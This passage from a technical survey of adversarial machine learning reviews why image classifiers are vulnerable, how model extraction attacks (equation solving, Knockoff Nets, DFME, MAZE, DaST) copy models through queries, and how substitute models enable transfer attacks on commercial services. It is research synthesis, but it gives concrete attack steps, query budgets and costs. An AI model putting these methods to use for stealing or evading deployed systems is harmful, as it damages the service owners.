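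Even without these problems, a correlation across 18 networks would not show that large regions cause vulnerability. Adversarial training could produce both robustness and smaller regions. Part of the correlation also follows from the definition of robustness, because if a network assigns the same label throughout the norm ball, no other class's region can overlap that ball. None of the networks was trained specifically to change the size of the regions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of region size from that of adversarial training.

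Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which the class region is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. Higher-dimensional regions are therefore closer in this model, but still too far away for a normal attack, since a budget of 8/255 allows a squared L2 change of at most 3.0.

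### Robust models and human categories

If networks fail because they rely on patterns that people ignore, a robust network might sort pictures more as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that the two confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They used an image generator so that the images would contain object-like shapes instead of noise. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images.

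On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's answers 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority view of the other nine participants predicted a person's answer in 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of cases. The classifiers' low agreement with people is partly a product of the design. The two models always disagreed and people had to pick one of their two labels, so each answer matched exactly one model, and the average over the four had to be about 50 per cent. Although the design allowed it, no model matched people much better than the others.

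Results for 17 other robust models are more informative, because Reznik and colleagues had not used them to make the images. The models agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Among these models, the researchers found no sign that the more robust ones agreed with people more often.

These images lie far outside the norm balls in which the models had learned to keep their labels unchanged, and adversarial training does little to constrain the decision boundary elsewhere. The study compares robust models only with people, so it doesn't show that adversarial training is useless for this purpose. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust model when it and a standard model labeled an image differently.

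### Where the explanations agree and differ

Most of the explanations describe different parts of the same process. The data contain fragile patterns that help predict the label, and a network trained only for accuracy uses them. It may store them in overlapping directions. Many small pixel changes then add up along those directions, and too little training data or wrong labels create further weaknesses. Large class regions could be a result of this process rather than a separate cause.

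The explanations conflict when someone treats one of them as the only cause. Nakkiran's black-and-white images have no fragile features, yet a network trained on them was easy to fool, so fragile features can't be the only cause. In his other experiment, a new network learned something useful from the PGD examples but not from his own adversarial examples, so bugs can't be the only cause either. The table lists tests for which the explanations predict different results.

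| Test | Account that predicts success | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A network learns to classify from adversarial examples with fixed wrong labels | fragile features | 23.7% with PGD examples, 2.5% with Nakkiran's |
| Ordinary training on filtered images gives robustness | fragile features | 42.2% at 3/255, 2.0% at 8/255 |
| Enough data removes the vulnerability | too little data | large gains, but a predicted plateau |
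| Less superposition, without adversarial training, gives robustness | superposition | confirmed only in toy models |
| Smaller class regions, without adversarial training, give robustness | oversized regions | no direct test on the 18 networks |

Superposition and fragile features are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because a network that drops a fragile feature also has fewer features to store. Testing a network with enough room to give every feature its own direction would distinguish them. If interference between features in superposition is the main cause of the vulnerability, this network should be robust even after standard training on ordinary photographs. If the main cause is fragile patterns in the data, the network would still use those patterns, and an attacker could still reverse them.

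## What counts as a copy of a model

A competitor may copy a model to sell the same predictions without paying for the training data, while someone planning an evasion attack wants a copy whose gradients resemble the target's. A copy can serve one purpose well and the other badly, so a claim that someone has "extracted" a model means little unless it states the goal.

### Three goals

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals. Let f be the target model and g the copy.

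- **Functional equivalence** requires g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x, including images that look like noise.
- **Fidelity** is the share of inputs on which g and f give the same label, whether or not it is correct. The inputs come from a stated distribution, usually ordinary test images.
- **Task accuracy** is the share of test images that g labels correctly, whatever label f gives them.

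Functional equivalence is the hardest to achieve. If the target returns scores, the copy has to return the same scores, so 6a + 8b − 7 is not functionally equivalent to the two-pixel classifier, even though its fidelity is 100 per cent. Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias that feed such a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it does not change the network's outputs, so no query can reveal which version the target uses.

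Fidelity and accuracy can pull in opposite directions, as two copies of the same target show on ten test images:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | | |
| Target | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | + | 80% | |
| Copy A | − | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | 90% | 70% |
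| Copy B | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | + | 70% | 90% |

The target gets images 5 and 10 wrong. Copy A gets both right and one other image wrong, so it is more accurate than the target but agrees with it on only seven images. Copy B repeats both of the target's errors. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) noted that a copy can predict the true labels better than the target and still match it poorly.

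A competitor would prefer copy A, but someone planning an evasion attack would prefer copy B, because more adversarial examples transfer from a faithful copy, according to Jagielski and colleagues. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that copies built for such attacks often do badly at the original task.

Many papers report only a copy's accuracy, but this still limits its fidelity. If the target has accuracy p and the copy has accuracy q on the same images, both are right on at least a fraction p + q − 1 of them, so fidelity is at least that high. It is at most 1 − |p − q|, because the models disagree whenever only one of them is right. For copy A, these limits are 70 and 90 per cent.

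Chance also limits fidelity when an attacker trains the copy. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on the same labelled images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured how often the networks' predictions agreed. Even with the same starting weights and the same order of images, they agreed on only 93.7 per cent of test images, because graphics processors add small random differences to the calculations. When both the starting weights and the order differed, agreement was 93.4 per cent on test images, 67.1 per cent on adversarial examples and 60.2 per cent on random noise. The copies thus differed most on inputs unlike the training images, where training had determined the target's answers least.

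Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and their copy agreed with its target on 97.6 per cent of test images. They conclude that an attacker can't exceed about 93.4 per cent fidelity, or agreement with the target, even with the target's exact training set, but that figure applies to a task on which the networks were only about 90 per cent accurate.

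No attack can guarantee functional equivalence for every network with a practical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks with 3k hidden units require on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values a pixel can take. With 256 values and 30 hidden units, that is about 10²⁴ queries. The networks in the proof return zero almost everywhere, so an attacker could search for a very long time before finding the few inputs with a nonzero output. Trained classifiers are not built like this, but an attack that claims to recover them exactly has to assume that they are not.

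### Training data and permitted distillation

Extraction differs from attacks that try to recover the model's training images. In model inversion, for example, the attacker searches for the image that a face recogniser classifies as a certain person with the highest probability, and the result can resemble that person's training photographs.

Extracting the model first can reduce the number of queries such an attack takes. Tramèr and colleagues studied a face recogniser for 40 people. Inverting it directly took about 20,600 queries per face, or more than 800,000 for all 40. They instead extracted the model with 41,216 queries and inverted the copy locally, with results that looked the same. In a few kinds of model, the parameters include training images. Kernel logistic regression, for instance, scores an input by comparing it with stored training examples, so an attacker who recovers its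 parameters also recovers some of the training data.

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, as many extraction attacks do. A developer who distils a large network into a smaller one normally owns both and has the large network's weights and original training images. An attacker doesn't have permission and usually has only the model's answers to queries. Some permitted distillation also uses only outputs, and it then differs from extraction only in being permitted.

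### Solving for the parameters

If the target is simple enough, an attacker can calculate its parameters directly. The two-pixel classifier has three unknown numbers, so three scores are enough:

- At (0, 0), the score is −3.5, which is the constant.
- At (1, 0), it is −0.5, so the weight of a is −0.5 + 3.5 = 3.
- At (0, 1), it is 0.5, so the weight of b is 0.5 + 3.5 = 4.

A linear classifier with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can copy it with d + 1 queries, however many images the developer used to train it. Returning a probability p instead of a score hardly hinders the attacker, who can recover the score as ln(p/(1 − p)). Rounding the probabilities also has little effect on the copy. If the service gave only two decimals, the three probabilities would be 0.03, 0.38 and 0.62, and the attacker would obtain 2.99a + 3.97b − 3.48.

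Tramèr and colleagues extracted linear two-class models in this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same labels as the targets on every input tested. At the lowest price Google then allowed, each attack would have cost less than $0.10. They also used their own account on Amazon's service to train a ten-class digit classifier with 64 input features. They copied it in 70 seconds with 650 queries, one for each parameter.

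With more than two classes or with hidden units, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker has to solve them by adjusting the copy's parameters until its outputs match the target's. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, trained on census data. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 98.17 per cent of test inputs and 94.32 per cent of random ones. With 11,125 queries, agreement was above 99.9 per cent on both.

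The method doesn't extend easily to deep image classifiers, which can have millions of parameters. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) note in *MAZE* that researchers had shown it to work only on networks with a single layer of 20 units. Cryptanalytic extraction, which looks for the points where ReLU units switch on or off, works on larger networks, and some of these attacks recover parameters from labels alone.

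### Training on answers to natural images

Most attackers of deep classifiers train their own network on the target's answers rather than trying to recover its weights. In *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), the attacker submits a sample of images from a public collection such as ImageNet, records the probabilities the target returns, and trains a network on the resulting pairs. The images need not resemble the target's training data. In an adaptive version, a learned policy chooses which images to submit next. The copy can have a different architecture from the target. Orekondy and colleagues report that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

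An unrelated picture can be useful because its scores still depend on the target's weights. In the two-pixel case, any image with a new combination of a and b provides another equation, whatever it depicts. But a deep network responds to many patterns, and pictures of the wrong kind may contain few of them. Truong, Walls and colleagues (*Data-Free Model Extraction*, 2020) and Kariyappa and colleagues tested how much the choice of images matters.

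| Target trained on | Images submitted | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 95.5% | 93.5% | Truong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.5% | 66.6% | Truong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 95.5% | 37.2% | Truong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.26% | 82.56% | Kariyappa and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 91.04% | 47.26% | Kariyappa and colleagues |
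| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 92.77% | Kariyappa and colleagues |

CIFAR-100 images work well as queries for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier because both datasets come from the same larger collection of small photographs. House numbers from SVHN are much less useful, and handwritten digits are less useful still. Classifiers trained on SVHN are easier to copy, and Truong and colleagues reached more than 84 per cent accuracy on SVHN by submitting only random noise. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) repeated Knockoff Nets on classifiers of indoor scenes, birds and everyday objects, and also found that success depends on how closely the queries resemble the target's training images. ImageNet pictures helped an attacker who had little other data, which the study attributes to their partial similarity to the targets' training images.

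An attacker who has the right images but no labels can copy a model with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used MixMatch, a method that trains on guessed labels for the images the attacker has not submitted as queries. With 250 queries, the copy reached 87.98 per cent accuracy and 88.79 per cent fidelity. Ordinary training on the answers to 4,000 queries gave slightly lower figures.

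"High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" also describes an attack on an ImageNet classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Querying it with about 1.3 million ImageNet images produced a copy with 96.24 per cent fidelity, counted over the five most likely classes. But a network with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet's own labels without querying the target, had 95.11 per cent fidelity. Two good classifiers of the same images agree most of the time anyway, so a fidelity figure should come with the figure for an independently trained model.

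### Extraction without any images

An attacker with no suitable pictures can train a second network, the generator, to make them. DFME, the method of Truong and colleagues, and MAZE both set the generator against the copy:

minimise over the copy S, maximise over the generator G: E[L(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))]

V is the target, z is random noise that the generator turns into an image, and L measures how much the copy's outputs differ from the target's. The generator learns to produce images on which the target and the copy disagree, and the copy learns to match the target on those images.

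If the copy of the two-pixel classifier is currently 5a − 2.5, its score differs from the target's by |4b − 2a − 1|, which is largest at (0, 1) and (1, 0). At (0, 1) the target gives 0.5 and the copy gives −2.5, so their labels differ too. Training on these two images makes the copy depend on b. This reduces the disagreement on them, so the generator then has to produce different images.

To improve the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of the disagreement, which depends on the target's hidden weights. Both methods estimate this gradient with extra queries on images shifted in random directions, much as the NES attack does. They then pass the estimate back through the generator, whose weights the attacker knows. Estimating the gradient for an image's 3,072 values takes far fewer queries than estimating it for the generator's millions of parameters.

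With m random directions, each update of the generator takes m + 1 queries per image, and each update of the copy takes one. MAZE uses ten directions and five updates of the copy per round. With 128 images per update, a round takes

128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries

and 30 million queries pay for about 14,600 rounds. Gradient estimation therefore uses 11 of every 16 queries. Even so, it is not the main reason for the high cost. DFME uses one direction and spends 71 per cent of its queries on training the copy. Of its 20 million queries for CIFAR-10, that is about 14 million images, nearly 300 times as many as in the target's training set. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE the true gradient, the copy's accuracy improved by only 3.8 per cent on average. Giving it 100 real training images instead reduced the number of queries by a factor of 2 to 24. This suggests that generated images cost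 so many queries mostly because each one teaches the copy much less than a real photograph.

Truong and colleagues attribute much of DFME's accuracy to how it measures disagreement between the copy and the original, which is by summing the absolute differences between their logits. MAZE uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, but the gradient of this divergence nearly vanishes as the copy improves. When DFME used the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1 to 76.7 per cent.

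Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 predictions. At that price, DFME's 20 million queries would cost $48,000, while querying 50,000 natural images would cost $120. Later methods try to reduce the cost of DFME's approach, and *CaBaGe* (2024) describes two of them. DisGUIDE trains the generator on disagreement between two or more copies, which an attacker can compute without querying the target. IDEAL submits the generated images that the copy classifies most confidently.

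### Why published figures are hard to compare

All the results in the table predate 2025. If a paper reports only accuracies, the fidelity column shows the range of values consistent with them.

| Method | Target | Queries | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solving, 2016 | 20 hidden units, census data | 11,125 | – | – | 99.96% |
| MixMatch, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 95.75% | 93.29% | 93.99% |
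| Knockoff Nets, rerun in 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.26% | 82.56% | 74.8–90.3% |
| DFME, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 83.6–92.6% |
| DFME, 2020 | SVHN | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | 91.4–99.0% |
| MAZE, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% | 82.1–97.6% |

MixMatch looks thousands of times more efficient than DFME, but it started with the target's training images, while DFME started with none. MAZE's copy is more accurate than DFME's at the listed budgets, but Truong and colleagues got only 45.6 per cent accuracy when they tried to reproduce MAZE on CIFAR-10. They had to work from the paper because its authors declined to share the code, and they used a different target network. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the method rather than the reproduction.

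Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found such problems throughout the field. They reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and grouped the attacks by the images available to the attacker, the outputs the target returns, and whether the copy shares the target's architecture. Attacks can be compared fairly only if they have the same starting conditions. A quarter of the 24 possible combinations had no papers, and none had more than 11.

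Papers also use the same words for different conditions. Some call an attack "data-free" only if it uses no real images at any stage, while others allow the attacker to train the generator on real photographs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), which uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two attacks, reserves 20 per cent of each dataset for the attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues would class this as the target's original data, which gives the attacker a much stronger starting point than unrelated public pictures. Only 18 of the 47 papers state whether the copy began with pre-trained weights, although such weights can improve the copy considerably.

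No measure of success appears in all 47 papers. Accuracy is the most common, but it means little without the target's own accuracy. Many papers leave out fidelity, which Tramèr and colleagues call "extraction accuracy" and Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity. Twelve papers report how well adversarial examples transfer from the copy to the target, but the largest change they allow to an image ranges from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger changes usually transfer more easily.

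Query counts have similar gaps. Papers often report the maximum number of queries allowed, even if the copy stopped improving earlier. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their counts exclude the queries used to choose settings such as learning rates, although early tests suggested that the result depends on those settings.

Nearly all this evidence comes from small images. Of the 47 papers, 45 use CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and only 8 use CIFAR-100. Oliynyk and colleagues found none that attacked a vision transformer, EfficientNet or BiT, the kinds of network that perform best on CIFAR-10. Researchers have also used extraction attacks on language models, but Oliynyk and colleagues consider the work outside image classification too scattered for general conclusions.

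By August 2025, researchers had hardly tested extraction on current image classifiers. More parameters could make these models harder to copy exactly, but high label agreement, or fidelity, may be easier to reach because accurate models disagree on few images. If the target and a pre-trained copy both label 98 per cent of test images correctly, their fidelity is at least 96 per cent, even if the attacker learned almost nothing from the target.

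## Copying a model in order to attack it

An attacker who only wants to fool a classifier needs only a rough copy of it, as long as the copy's gradients point in roughly the same direction as the original's. Biggio and colleagues fooled a detector of malicious PDFs this way in 2013. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers that return only labels. They call the copy a substitute. For handwritten digits, an attacker needs only about a hundred images to start building one.

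### Growing a training set from a few images

The attack has five steps:

1. Collect a small seed set, for example ten images of each digit, and ask the target for their labels.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images, and train the substitute on the labelled set.
3. Make one new image from each image in the set by moving it a short distance along the signs of the substitute's gradient.
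4. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the set and train the substitute again from scratch. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
5. Attack the substitute with a white-box method such as FGSM, and submit the altered images to the target.

Papernot and colleagues call step 3 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation and write it as

S_{ρ+1} = {x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ

S_ρ is the set after ρ rounds, and Õ(x) is the target's label for x. J_F is the Jacobian of the substitute F. The square brackets select its row for that label, which measures how fast the substitute's output for the class changes with each pixel. The step size λ was 0.1. Each round doubles the set, so n seed images require n · 2^ρ queries in all, and 100 images grow to 6,400 in six rounds. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise as queries instead, the substitutes did not learn.

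With a positive λ, the formula often moves images away from the decision boundary. Suppose the current substitute for the two-pixel classifier has the score 4a + 2b − 3. Both models label (0.7, 0.6) positive, and both of the substitute's weights are positive, so the new query is (0.8, 0.7). The target's score rises from 1.0 to 1.7, and the attacker learns little from the label. With λ = −0.1, the next two queries would be (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4). The target labels the first positive and the second negative, so the boundary must lie between them.

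Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reverse the sign of λ every few rounds. They suggest that this helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels past their valid range, and they have to be clipped. The reversed steps may also help by moving toward the boundary, as in the two-pixel example. On MNIST, reversing the sign raised a substitute network's agreement with a target network from 78.01 to 89.28 per cent after nine rounds.

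A second refinement, reservoir sampling, stops the number of queries from doubling every round. After σ ordinary rounds, the attacker extends only κ randomly chosen images per round, so the total over ρ rounds is n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With n = 100 starting images, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. When the attacker used both refinements, the copy agreed with the target network 82.90 per cent of the time.

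### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on commercial services that automatically train classifiers on a customer's data. They uploaded MNIST digits to their own accounts, so they were not attacking products in use, but the services did not reveal how they had built the models. One service, MetaMind, took 36 hours to train a network with 94.97 per cent accuracy. The table shows the percentage of test digits that each service's model misclassified after the researchers altered them using FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

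| Target | Queries | Network as substitute | Logistic regression as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, seed of 150 MNIST digits | 9,600 | 84.24 | – |
| MetaMind, seed of 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.72 | – |
| Amazon | 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 |
| Amazon, both refinements | 2,000 | 95.68 | 95.83 |
| Google | 800 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.17 | 92.05 |
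| Google, both refinements | 2,000 | 91.57 | 97.72 |

The paper gives only one query count for MetaMind, 6,400, which fits the hand-drawn seed set. By the same doubling rule, the 150 MNIST digits behind the better-known figure of 84.24 per cent required 9,600 queries. One of the researchers drew the hand-drawn set on a laptop trackpad, and the attack succeeded with it, which shows that the attacker doesn't need images from the target's dataset.

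Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression, which has a linear score for each class. That helps explain why a logistic regression substitute did so well after 800 queries. Amazon also returned probabilities, which the researchers discarded to keep the attack label-only. An attacker who used the probabilities could in principle have solved for a functionally equivalent model with 785 queries, one for each pixel and one for the constant term.

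These rates depend heavily on the budget. Against a target that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the transfer rate was 22.35 per cent at a budget of 0.25 and 85.22 per cent at 0.5. A budget of 0.3 is also large enough to change the true class of some MNIST digits, although FGSM does not search for such changes. The rates also include digits that the services already misclassified without any alteration, which were 5 to 8 per cent of the test set. Transfer rates were lower, at 64 to 69 per cent, against a locally trained classifier of German traffic signs.

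### Attacks across different kinds of classifier

The attacker computes gradients only on the substitute, so the target doesn't need to have any. A decision tree, for example, has no useful gradient because it classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on its pixels. A nearest-neighbour classifier has none either, because it returns the most common label among the training images most similar to the input.

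Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST and tested how often adversarial examples made on one fooled the others. Examples made on logistic regression fooled a support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible margin, 91.43 per cent of the time, and a decision tree 87.42 per cent of the time. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with other models' examples succeeding 0.82 to 38.27 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all five models gave only partial protection, because examples from logistic regression still fooled it 44.14 per cent of the time. The comparison may understate how well the decision tree works as a source of examples, because the changes computed on it were about a tenth as large as those from the other models.

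They then built substitutes for all five. With both refinements, a substitute network gave the same label as the target on only 48.62 per cent of test digits when the target was the decision tree, compared with 77 to 83 per cent for the other four. The decision tree was the hardest model to copy, but it was also among the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for other models. Support vector machines made poor substitutes. They matched about 80 per cent of another support vector machine's labels but only 12 per cent of the deep network's, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

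### Substitutes made without real images

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for a seed set. Like the later DFME and MAZE, it trains a generator against the copy. Such a generator may produce images of only a few classes, so DaST gives it a separate branch for each class and adds a penalty when the copy does not give a branch's image that branch's label. The penalty uses the copy's label because the attacker can't compute gradients through the target.

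Zhou and colleagues also attacked each target with adversarial examples made on an independent network, which was trained on real training images with their true labels and without querying the target. The table shows untargeted transfer rates for the iterated sign method, with the copy's accuracy on clean test images in brackets.

| Target | Independent network | DaST, using probabilities | DaST, using labels |
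|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, local | 85.70% | 96.36% (97.82%) | 64.61% (83.95%) |
| MNIST, Microsoft Azure | 66.25% | 96.42% (79.35%) | 98.35% (90.75%) |
| CIFAR-10, local | 59.18% | 59.71% (25.15%) | 28.42% (20.35%) |

The Azure target was the example model from Microsoft's own tutorial, with an accuracy of only 91.93 per cent. The copies did far better than the independent network on this target but had no clear advantage on CIFAR-10. There, the copy trained on probabilities did half a point better than the independent network, but it also changed the images more, with an average L2 norm of 1.18 compared with 1.01. Under PGD it did worse, at 29.10 per cent compared with 35.40. An attacker who already had the CIFAR-10 data would have gained nothing from copying the CIFAR-10 target with DaST.

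The changes to the MNIST images were very large, with an average L2 norm of about 4.8. The closest images of a 4 and a 9 that Goodfellow found in the dataset were 2.83 apart.

The copy's architecture strongly affected how often the adversarial examples transferred. The CIFAR-10 target was a VGG-16 network, and the copy in the table was a ResNet-50. When the copy was a VGG-13, a close relative of the target, the iterated method's transfer rate rose from 59.71 to 93.13 per cent. But FGSM examples from that copy transferred only 6.87 per cent of the time, even though FGSM changed the images more. Zhou and colleagues did not test a VGG-13 trained independently of the target, so it is unclear how much of the high transfer rate came from the copying and how much from the similar design.

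### Whether a more faithful copy attacks better

Researchers often assume that a copy with higher fidelity has a decision boundary more like the target model's, so its adversarial examples transfer better to the target. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for aiming at fidelity in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*.

The two-pixel classifier shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose again that a equals b in every ordinary image. The tilted classifier, −20a + 27b − 3.5, then has 100 per cent fidelity to the target, 3a + 4b − 3.5. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on the tilted classifier turns (0.7, 0.7) into (0.95, 0.45), which the target still labels positive. A second copy, 3a + 4b − 5, has its boundary in the wrong place and agrees with the target on only 79 per cent of ordinary images if their brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1. But it has the same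 gradient as the target, and the same attack on it gives (0.45, 0.45), which the target wrongly labels negative. Transfer depends on how the models' outputs change as an attack moves an image away from the ordinary ones, which fidelity on ordinary images does not measure.

In practice, a substitute's accuracy is loosely related to how well its adversarial examples transfer. Papernot and colleagues concluded from three traffic-sign substitutes that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. The substitute with 60.12 per cent accuracy transferred at least about as well as two with 71.42 per cent. In their larger experiment on MNIST, however, nine substitute architectures had accuracies of 69 to 83 per cent and transfer rates of 43 to 76 per cent, and the correlation between the two is 0.88, or 0.81 without the substitute that shared the target's architecture. Removing the convolutional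 layers may have harmed accuracy and transfer separately, though. In another test, a larger λ changed accuracy by no more than 3 per cent but cut the transfer rate at a budget of 0.25 from 22.35 to 10.82 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues measured fidelity itself. Their attacker first trains the copy on unlabelled images, then queries the target with the images on which the copy is least certain. They compared several kinds of preliminary training. BAE learns to compress and reconstruct images, and DAE does the same with noisy images. SimCLR and MoCo learn to recognise two altered versions of an image as related. The table shows fidelity and FGSM transfer rates, in per cent, for copies made with 2,000 queries. A perturbation budget of 0.03 is close to 8/255.

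| Preliminary training | CIFAR-10 fidelity | Transfer at 0.03 | Transfer at 0.06 | STL10 fidelity | Transfer at 0.03 | Transfer at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 41.27 | 18.44 | 58.61 | 36.80 | 7.77 | 19.98 |
| DAE | 45.02 | 16.77 | 50.81 | 38.22 | 7.91 | 19.19 |
| SimCLR | 70.19 | 42.69 | 82.70 | 62.39 | 12.39 | 32.02 |
| MoCo | 76.40 | 43.99 | 82.64 | 74.48 | 12.13 | 32.81 |

Copies with fidelity above 60 per cent transferred much better than those below 50. Among the better copies, more fidelity made almost no difference. On STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes, MoCo's fidelity was 12 points higher than SimCLR's, but their transfer rates differed by less than one point. The target mattered more than these differences in fidelity. MoCo's fidelity was about 75 per cent on both datasets, yet at a budget of 0.03 its examples transferred 44 per cent of the time on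 CIFAR-10 and 12 per cent on STL10. At a budget of 0.15, nearly all the CIFAR-10 differences disappeared, with transfer rates of 86 to 90 per cent. Random guessing among ten classes would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, so at that budget the attack had probably ruined the images for any classifier.

Zhao and colleagues also copied commercial services. They reached 95.1 per cent fidelity to Clarifai's filter for unsafe images, which has only two classes, with 1,800 queries that cost $2.16. A 17-class flower classifier hosted by Microsoft was much harder to copy, and 1,500 queries gave 50 per cent fidelity. They measured transfer only on the local CIFAR-10 and STL10 targets, so it's not known how well the copies of the commercial models would have helped an attacker.

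One reason for the loose relation is that fidelity comes mostly from inputs that both the copy and the target classify correctly. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) found that copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers reproduce a target's correct predictions significantly better than its errors, and that more accurate targets yield higher fidelity. Adversarial examples exploit errors, where the copy resembles the target least. The networks that Jagielski and colleagues retrained on the same data also agreed much less often on adversarial examples than on test images.

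Recent work has not settled how much fidelity an attacker's copy needs. Xiao (2025), in *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods*, argues that with good starting weights and a compatible architecture, an attacker can reproduce a target neuron by neuron, and that such precise copies make later attacks more dangerous. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* examines whether high-fidelity copies behave like their targets, but in terms of fairness, not adversarial examples. Few studies report both fidelity and transfer. Oliynyk and colleagues note that papers on substitutes for evasion often measure only transfer, and recommend also reporting accuracy and fidelity.

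Independent surrogates have become a strong alternative to copies. The transfer attacks OPS, on classifiers, and O-Attack, on models that describe images, usually succeed at 16/255 with public surrogates and no queries to the target. The studies that tested them did not test copies of the same targets, so they don't show that copying would have done worse. But these attacks set a high standard, and a paper that compares its copy only with other copies doesn't show whether the copy meets it.

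### When copying saves queries

A copy costs many queries at the start and almost none afterwards, while a direct query attack pays for each image separately. Suppose a copy costs Q queries and its adversarial examples transfer at rate p, and a direct attack always succeeds with q queries per image. An attacker with N images can use the copy first and then attack the remaining (1 − p)N images directly. The copy saves queries if

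Q + (1 − p)Nq < Nq, or N > Q/(pq)

This leaves out the single query per image needed to check whether an example has transferred. For MetaMind with the hand-drawn seed set, Q is 6,400 and p is 0.79. If we assume that a direct attack takes 1,000 queries per image, copying uses fewer queries in total from the ninth image onwards. With the larger seed set, Q is 9,600 and p is 0.84, so the break-even point is 11.4 images. If a direct attack took only 100 queries per image, copying with the hand-drawn set would use fewer queries after about 81 images.

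An attacker who copies a model without real images must attack far more images before the copy saves queries. Zhou and colleagues report that DaST used 20 million queries to copy the Azure model from labels alone. The Boundary Attack fooled the same model every time with 671 queries per image, and its changes to the images were about as large as those made with the copy. The break-even point is therefore 20,000,000/(0.98 × 671), or about 30,000 images. With access to probabilities, DaST converged after 2 million queries, which lowers the break-even point to about 3,100 images.

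An attacker who already has an independent surrogate should count only the copy's improvement over it. If the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer at rate p₀, the break-even point becomes Q/((p − p₀)q). Examples from the independent network fooled the Azure model 66.25 per cent of the time, so the label-only copy would have to be used on about 93,000 images to break even. On CIFAR-10, p was hardly higher than p₀, so the copy would practically never break even.

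Besides the number of queries, an attacker has to consider how easily the service can detect them. Zhou and colleagues point out that every query in DaST is a different image, whereas a direct attack sends many variants of one picture, which a service can notice more easily. However, a service can also check for signs of copying with detectors such as PRADA.

### Using a surrogate to guide queries

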